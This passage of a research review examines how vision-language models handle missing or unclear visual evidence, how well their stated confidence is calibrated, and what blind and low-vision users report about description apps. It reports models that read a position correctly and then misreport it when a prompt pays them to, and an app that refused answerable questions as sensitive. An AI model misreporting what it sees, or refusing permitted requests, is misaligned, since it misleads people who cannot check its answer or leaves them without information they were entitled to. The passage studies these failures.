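Hong and Quan tried to reduce the problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with preference tuning that favoured the model's answer to the real photograph over its reply to the black picture. Afterwards, the model answered 99.7% of questions about black pictures, up from 45.8%. They take this as a sign that changing a model's output doesn't change how it uses images. But they had picked the training examples with the old, faulty labelling rule. If those examples resembled the test cases, about two thirds of the rejected replies were refusals (46.9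 / 72.4), so the training mostly taught the model not to refuse.

### Questions that a photograph can't answer

A black or missing picture is unusual, while ordinary photographs leave out facts all the time. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, collected 12,158 questions that 2,334 ordinary and AI-generated pictures can't answer. There are four kinds, with examples here for the birthday photograph:

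| Kind | Number of questions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context dependent | 3,122 | Why did the man choose a white cake? |
| False premise | 2,623 | What breed is the dog beside him? |
| Subjective or philosophical | 3,983 | Does the scene show that life is fleeting? |
| Vague description | 2,430 | What is the thing doing over there? |

The team tested 28 models and used other models to score their replies on three measures. The main one is the refusal rate, the share of questions for which a model declined, directly or indirectly, to give a definite answer. The other two are scores from 1 to 10, one for how good a reason the model gave for each refusal and one for how helpful each reply was overall.

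The average refusal rate was 21.3%. Llama-3.2-90B had the highest rate, 55.3%, and QVQ-72B, a model of similar size, had the lowest, 7.4%. The correlation between model size and refusal rate was 0.46. On average, the models scored 6.1 for their reasons for refusing and 7.0 for overall helpfulness. Llama-3.2-90B refused most often but scored lowest on both.

Zhu and colleagues first tested their questions on five strong models and kept only the questions that at least three models tried to answer. This makes the benchmark harder and lowers the refusal rate by design, so the 21.3% doesn't show how often these models would refuse unanswerable questions in general.

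A model can be honest without refusing to answer. It should correct a false premise and ask for clarification when a question is vague. Someone who asks whether a scene shows that life is fleeting probably wants an opinion, and a model can give one without misreporting the picture. Subjective questions like this make up a third of the benchmark, and most models refused fewer than 5% of them. If the average refusal rate for subjective questions was 5%, the rate for the other three kinds was about 29%. The context-dependent questions best test whether a model admits a lack of evidence, and they and the false-premise questions received the most refusals.

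Training on examples of honest replies raised InternVL2.5-8B's refusal rate on these questions from 13.1% to 95.7%. Its score on a general test of college-level questions fell by less than 2 points, so it hadn't started to refuse everything. But the score for the reasons it gave dropped from 5.1 to 3.3, close to the range for refusals that give no reason. The model may have learned to recognise the style of these questions without learning to check what is missing from the picture.

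### Unanswerable questions and hard ones

A model is right to refuse when asked what filling is inside an uncut cake, because no photograph can show it. But it should not refuse when asked the colour of a shirt in dim light, because the picture contains some evidence and a refusal would withhold that information from the user.

The questions in MoHoBench can't be answered from the pictures, and none are about details that are merely hard to see. Zhu and colleagues added noise to 250 pictures, or darkened them by reducing the contrast, and repeated the questions with five models. The refusal rate generally fell with noise, even though the questions were still unanswerable, while the effect of lower contrast varied between models. The team's explanation is that the models still recognised parts of the noisy pictures and became overconfident, but this is a guess, since the experiment didn't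 measure what they recognised.

A test of caution would start with a question that the picture answers, gradually make the evidence fainter, and check whether the model's wording becomes more hesitant before its answer becomes wrong. Zhang's blurring experiment comes close to this, and answers often barely changed when the relevant object was blurred. However, the experiment measured token probabilities, not whether the model expressed doubt.

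### Confidence scores that models write themselves

Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. The usual way to check such numbers is the expected calibration error. A program sorts the answers into groups b by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. If a model gives 90% confidence for every answer and 60% of its answers are correct, the error is 0.3.

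A single number can't show whether the model is unsure of what it sees or of what follows from it. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to describe the picture, reason about it, and then give separate scores for the two steps. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score:

overall = 2 · visual · reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

If a model's confidence is 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning, its overall confidence is 0.45. The training rewards correct answers and penalises the squared difference between the overall confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

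The visual score needs a target of its own, but no one had labelled whether each description was right. The method therefore estimates how certain the model is of what it sees:

visual certainty = log(change when most of the picture is hidden) − log(entropy of the description)

The estimate is high when the description depends on the picture and the model has little doubt about its words. It separated correct captions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 74.6%, with Gemini-3-Pro as the judge. It can miss confident errors, because a model that confidently misreads a navy shirt as black can score high on both dependence on the picture and certainty.

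Training reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's average calibration error from 0.421 to 0.098 across 13 benchmarks, most of them mathematical. Much of the improvement came from better answers, as accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. The original model was overconfident nearly everywhere, so the higher accuracy would have cut the error to about 0.21 even if its confidence had not changed.

Stronger evidence comes from a test without pictures. On a set of mathematical questions about diagrams, the average confidence was:

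| Model | With the picture | Without the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| After ordinary confidence training | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| After VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

The untrained model still reported 70% confidence on questions about diagrams it had never received. Training visual confidence separately lowered this much more than training with one overall score did.

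#### Does the number reflect the reasoning before it?

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether stated confidence depends on the text that the model writes first. They replaced one part of that text with a different version and compared the probabilities of each confidence score before and after. These are the shares of cases in which the probabilities hardly changed, over four mathematical benchmarks:

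| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Next they hid the text from the model when it had to state its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the text, but rose again when they hid all of it. They also looked at places where the model had written "wait" or "let me recheck". In the untrained model, confidence changed by at most 0.02 at 78.5% of these points, and it didn't systematically fall in either model.

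Some of this insensitivity is reasonable, because two different descriptions of a diagram can both be right, and a model that writes "wait" may go on to correct a mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test that compared a correct version with one containing a single error. In the description of the picture, the error was a false number, count, position, colour or object. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained 4B model's confidence was on average only 0.059 higher for the correct versions, and the difference was 0.053 after VL-Calibration. Errors in the description had the least effect.

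Even this test isn't quite fair to the models. The researchers changed the description but left the correct answer in place, so high confidence in the answer was still justified. A model could also judge its answer from the picture, which was still there. But VL-Calibration's visual score is supposed to rate the description itself, so a false colour or position should lower it.

The two studies are compatible. After VL-Calibration, a model's confidence score falls sharply when the picture is missing, but changes much less when the model's description of the picture is wrong. A user can treat the score as a rough guide to how often such answers are correct, but not as a check on a particular detail in the description.

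Neither study breaks confidence down by error type. Xiao, Xu and Gan report their results by benchmark, and Yang and colleagues combine false counts, positions, colours and objects in one score. The closest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found that wrong answers about relations tend to have higher entropy, but entropy measures token probabilities, not the confidence a model states. We therefore don't know whether models are more overconfident about counts than about colours.

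### Advisers paid to misreport

In all of these tests, the model lacks evidence or ignores it, and nothing rewards a particular false answer. *Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) adds such a reward. A model reports the position of a red circle above a numbered line to a client, who can't see the picture and will move to exactly the number reported. The model gets the true position as a picture, as text, or as both. According to the prompt, the model's simulated payment is highest if the client ends up three units to one side of the circle.

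Four small open models took part. The table gives the share of 120 scenes in which each model reported exactly the false number that paid best, and how often it read the position correctly when a separate question asked for it without mentioning payment:

| Model | Reads the position correctly | False report, text | False report, picture and text | False report, picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
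| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63% | 16% | 18% | 5% |
| InternVL3-2B | 68% | 100% | 100% | 23% |

The lower rates for pictures don't show that the models were more honest. Gemma and InternVL3 often misread the position, so they couldn't work out the false number reliably. Qwen2.5-VL-3B could read every scene, but only 20 of its 33 other reports gave the true position, and the other 13 were wrong in some other way.

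When the prompt added that the client wanted the true position, the two Qwen models and InternVL3 still gave the false number in every text scene. In another version, the model had to write down its own reading before reporting. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote the correct position in all 120 picture scenes and then reported the paid number in 117 of them.

This is closer to lying than anything in the tests without pictures. A lie, in the usual sense, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept. When Gemini-3-Pro made up a licence plate, there was no true plate number to conceal. Here the model's own output contains the true position, the report contradicts it in a predictable direction, and someone relies on the report. A better vision encoder would make such false reports more frequent. Teaching a model to admit missing evidence wouldn't help, because the model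 already has the evidence.

Whether this counts as lying depends on intent, and Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent. The models may have treated the sentence about payment as an instruction. Qwen2.5-VL-3B also gave the false number every time when the prompt didn't mention payment and stated only that the client should end up three units away. Its behaviour also varied with wording. Across five paraphrases of the payment sentence, it gave the false number in as few as 7 and as many as all 120 of the text scenes, which is hard to reconcile with a settled aim to deceive.

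### Is honesty the right frame?

The studies differ in how much they use the language of honesty. Zhu and colleagues define an honest model as one that recognises the limits of its knowledge and faithfully conveys what it does know. They separate the accuracy of a statement, which they treat as a matter of hallucination, from the model's awareness that it can't answer reliably, which they treat as a matter of honesty. Asadi and colleagues describe similar behaviour without calling it dishonest.

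One objection to calling a model dishonest when it describes a missing image is that dishonesty requires a belief to misrepresent, and a model without an image may have no belief about it. Asadi and colleagues suspect the habit comes from training, in which a model is given an image and a question and has to produce the right answer. If the wording of the question is often enough to predict that answer, the model can learn to rely on it. A detailed description of a missing X-ray would then be the usual continuation of a question about an X-ray, with nothing concealed. Calling the model dishonest would suggest a motive that nobody has shown, and could lead developers to look for a deceptive goal when the cause is a gap in the training examples.

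People need accurate reports of the evidence whether or not the model has beliefs. A fuel gauge has no beliefs, but a driver can still run out of fuel if the gauge shows half a tank when its sensor is disconnected. Similarly, a diagnosis based on a photograph that failed to upload can mislead the person who receives it. Researchers can test for this problem without settling what a model believes, by removing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes or the model reports that something is missing.

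The reply justifies demanding truthful reports better than it justifies using the word "honesty". For made-up descriptions, the experiments show only that the descriptions are unsupported. The word "honesty" is easier to justify when a model writes down the true value and then reports another, though even there "misreporting" avoids guessing at motives. The demand is realistic in at least an easy case, since Qwen3-VL-32B refused to answer or mentioned the problem for 98% of black pictures. An ordinary photograph that leaves out one fact is much harder, because almost everything else in it makes the question seem answerable.

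## Reports from people who rely on image descriptions

Blind and low-vision people use vision-language models to read food labels, match clothes and find dropped earphones. Many use phone apps such as Microsoft's Seeing AI and Be My AI, which runs on OpenAI's models. Users usually can't compare an answer with the photograph, so they may not discover an error until it causes trouble, and they never discover some errors.

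### First descriptions and follow-up questions

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 13 blind and 7 low-vision people an app to use for two weeks in late 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o described each photo in one sentence, and participants could then ask questions about it. The researchers compared the app's output with the photos, so their figures include errors that the participants missed.

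The first descriptions contained nothing false in 91.8% of cases, but the answers to questions were much worse. Participants asked 549 questions that were answerable from the photos, and 56.6% of the replies were fully correct. Another 22.2% contained false information, and most of the rest were incomplete answers or refusals. Excluding refusals and technical failures, 122 of the remaining 468 answers, or 26%, contained something false.

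A model writing a one-sentence description can keep to what is obvious, but a model answering a question has to address a particular detail. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings also rewards plausible answers over admitting uncertainty, but a diary study can't test that. Their accuracy figures exclude 77 questions they judged unanswerable from the photos, where admitting uncertainty matters most.

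Questions about printed text had the highest error rate, with false information in 34.6% of 156 replies. Questions about where something was had a rate nearly as high, 31.8%, but that figure comes from only about seven wrong replies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 55%. Questions about visual features such as colour had the highest share of fully correct replies, at 77.1%. There was no separate category for counting.

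### The errors people noticed

Two other studies asked users what had gone wrong. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 Be My AI users, 10 of them blind and 4 with low vision, and collected 50 of the app's descriptions from participants and social media. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States about identifying household products. These examples come from the three studies:

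| Error | What happened | How it came to light | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented object | The app described an object behind a woman | She searched, then asked someone | Xie and colleagues |
| Invented object | The app described objects next to a woman's dogs | She knew her own home | Xie and colleagues |
| Wrong variety | The app named the wrong kind of lotion | Someone noticed a white film on the user's skin | Garg and colleagues |
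| Wrong state | The app saw no mould on a mouldy cheese | A friend looked | Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues |
| Wrong position | The app misplaced a button on a car stereo | The user checked straight away | Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues |
| Misread number | The app gave the wrong aeroplane seat | Boarding became confusing | Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues |

Many of the most worrying mistakes are misidentified products, which tests of everyday objects barely cover. The app identified one survey respondent's canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. Errors about people's attributes were also common in the interviews. For example, the app described a woman with a hidden ponytail as having short hair and got her gender wrong.

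None of the three studies gives a clear example of miscounted objects, although counting is among the weakest skills in laboratory tests. The closest case is a misread number of servings on a food package. People may rarely ask an app to count, or they may ask a person instead. Survey respondents considered people more reliable than AI for counting and reading text.

The respondents rated missing critical information as their most common problem, at 3.82 on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Partly correct captions followed at 3.32, inaccurate ones at 3.24, extra false details at 3.01 and completely made-up captions at 2.66. The order fits the laboratory finding that models misstate details more often than they invent whole objects. But people can only report the errors they notice. Someone who asks for the colour of a lipstick will notice if the app leaves it out, but probably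 not if it names the wrong shade.

### Checking without sight

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people who often use image-description tools. The interviewees checked the tools by trying them first in familiar, low-risk situations, using their other senses, asking sighted people and switching between apps. Participants in other studies also took a second photo or asked the model more questions. Each of these checks catches only some errors.

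**Touch, hearing and memory.** People can feel that a chair is on the left or that there are three cups on a table, so touch and hearing should catch many errors of position and number within reach. Neither can reveal a colour or a printed dose, and a can of pears feels like a can of peaches. In *Understanding how blind users handle object recognition errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) had 12 blind and low-vision people look for mistakes made by an object recogniser. Garg and colleagues report that the participants found only about half of the mistakes, even after repeated attempts, possibly because the products were similar in size and shape. The recogniser only named objects, so the figure may not hold for long descriptions.

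Taking a second photo helps if the first was blurred or cut off. It is less likely to help if the model is relying on its language prior, because it will probably give the same answer again.

Someone who checks a description from Seeing AI with Be My AI may be asking the same model twice, because both apps have used OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. Models from different companies can also share mistakes, as GPT-4o and Qwen did on the pictures designed to mislead Qwen.

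**Asking again.** Slides on the American Foundation for the Blind's website (AFB, 2024) describe a user who told Be My AI to prove that a dog was a guide dog. It replied that it wasn't sure. Backing down was useful here, but a model may also back down from a true statement. Users also found that answers sometimes got worse once a conversation exceeded five to ten messages.

Asking a sighted person is the best way to check colour, text and state, but it takes time and reduces privacy. In the survey, 56% of respondents said that when personal privacy mattered most, they would use mostly or only AI. More than half checked product captions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often, and over 45% would rely mostly on AI to read a medication label. One respondent discovered an error only because a prescription was taking too long to finish.

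### Comparing nine descriptions at once

Since people already compare apps, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that does it for them. It asks three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to describe a picture three times each, then sums up where the nine descriptions agree and differ. Fifteen blind participants, some with light perception, had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable. Each saw three pictures with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions and three with the summary:

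| | One description | List of nine | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Flagged claims that the picture couldn't confirm | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the summary as with one description. Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so the share of errors they caught may not have risen as much. The team also chose difficult pictures, so the drop in perceived reliability may be larger than everyday photos would justify.

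With single descriptions, however, participants found only seven false claims in 45 viewings, even though they were looking for problems. More than half of their 24 flags concerned missing detail, and five concerned hedged wording. The models' assured tone can make errors harder to notice for the people least able to check them. One participant judged a description of a chart to be very reliable because it contained no words such as "perhaps", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

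When participants had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on inconsistencies between them, which were the reason for 112 of the 118 flags for the summary. This method can't catch an error that all three models make. It can also lead users to doubt a true statement that only one model mentioned, as when a participant distrusted a correct detail about Romania on a map. But comparing descriptions can teach users about the models. One participant said that if he were holding a bottle, he could feel whether it was square or round and would then distrust the model that got it wrong.

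### Whose fault is a wrong answer?

According to the AFB slides, blind users tended to blame themselves. "If I get a bad response, I gave it a bad prompt," one said. Another thought that Be My AI had confused the left and right hands because the image hadn't uploaded correctly, although models often get positions wrong even when the image uploads correctly.

Garg and colleagues found that photo quality affects accuracy when they tested four models on 1,859 product photos that blind people had taken. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of the products in good photos, 75% in photos with problems such as blur, poor framing or rotation, and 69% in photos with several problems. But the team had kept only photos that most sighted annotators could describe, so although these problems made the task harder, the model failed on photos that most people could have described. When a photo is too poor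 to read, the model could say so instead of naming a product.

Self-blame can also make errors harder to find. People who think they asked badly will reword the question, and may accept the next confident answer without wondering whether the model can read the label. Not everyone blames themselves, however. The title of Garg and colleagues' paper comes from a respondent who blamed the fact that non-disabled people trained the models. None of these studies measured how many users blame themselves and how many blame the system.

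### What nobody noticed

In the diary study, participants rated their trust after each use, and the average was 3.76 out of 5. They gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 completed entries, although 122 answers contained false information. These counts aren't strictly comparable, because an entry can contain several answers and 105 entries were incomplete. Low ratings typically came when someone could check the answer at once, as with the mouldy cheese. People can't check so quickly when the answer gives a wrong cooking time or a medicine strength of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

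Better descriptions may make the remaining errors harder to catch. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking because the answers had so often been right. Skipping the check is sensible for a typical answer but risky for a medicine label, and average accuracy does not reflect this difference in risk.

No one knows how many errors go unnoticed in daily life. Interviews and surveys can't count them. The diary study can, but its 20 participants were experienced users who knew that researchers would see their photos and had been told not to base critical decisions on the app alone. They submitted between 5 and 62 entries each, so a few people supplied much of the data. The models in all of these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read labels more accurately.

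### Hedging, silence or another photo

When asked how the app should handle uncertainty, several participants in the diary study said they wanted a best guess with a warning. One suggested wording such as "I can't be too sure", followed by the most likely answer. Another wanted estimates with caveats about things the app had left out, such as a person's eye colour. Participants also asked for neutral language. One called it "manipulative" when the app described a setting as warm, and some of the Be My AI users objected to being told that a dog looked happy.

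Users disliked refusals, which fits the survey respondents' complaints about missing information. The app in the diary study refused to answer 10.8% of the questions, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive, so the refusals mostly withheld information that was in the photo. It read out one participant's salary letter but wouldn't read another's envelope. When text was too unclear to read, the app tended to give a confident answer instead of reporting that the text was unreadable.

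A request for another photo helps only if the user knows what to change. One Be My AI user was told that her picture was blurry and that she should put the label in the frame, but she didn't know how. Of the 47 survey respondents who commented on Be My AI's feedback about photos, 26 found it helpful and 21 had mixed or negative views. "You have to tell someone how to fix it," one wrote. Participants in the diary study wanted instructions they could follow without sight, such as to keep the phone still or turn the receipt the right way up. Each attempt also takes time, and 63% of survey respondents already needed two or three photos to identify a product.

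Constant hedging also has drawbacks. If the diary app had attached a warning to every answer, about 74% of the warnings would have been on answers with nothing false in them. For the first descriptions, it would have been 92%. Users would soon learn to ignore a warning that appears every time, but a screen reader would still read it aloud. In Chen and colleagues' study, 13 of the 15 participants found the list of nine descriptions too much to process, and some found even the combined description tiring.

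People also disagree about the form a warning should take. When Chen and colleagues offered four ways to show how well the models' answers supported a detail, five participants preferred the names of the models that agreed, four preferred percentages and four preferred no indication. Two chose phrases such as "well-supported", which others found ambiguous. Participants were most interested in seeing disagreements between the models when a mistake would be serious, for example with medicine or the path of a tornado.

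Selective warnings would suit these preferences better, but the model must identify which details are doubtful, and laboratory tests suggest that stated confidence changes little when a single detail is wrong. Even without precise confidence, a warning can be useful if it includes a check the user can do. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give the example of an app that is moderately confident some fruit is ripe and suggests feeling and smelling it before eating. For a medicine label, where touch and smell don't help, the app could suggest asking a pharmacist. These are design proposals, and the studies here didn't test whether such wording reduces users' mistakes.
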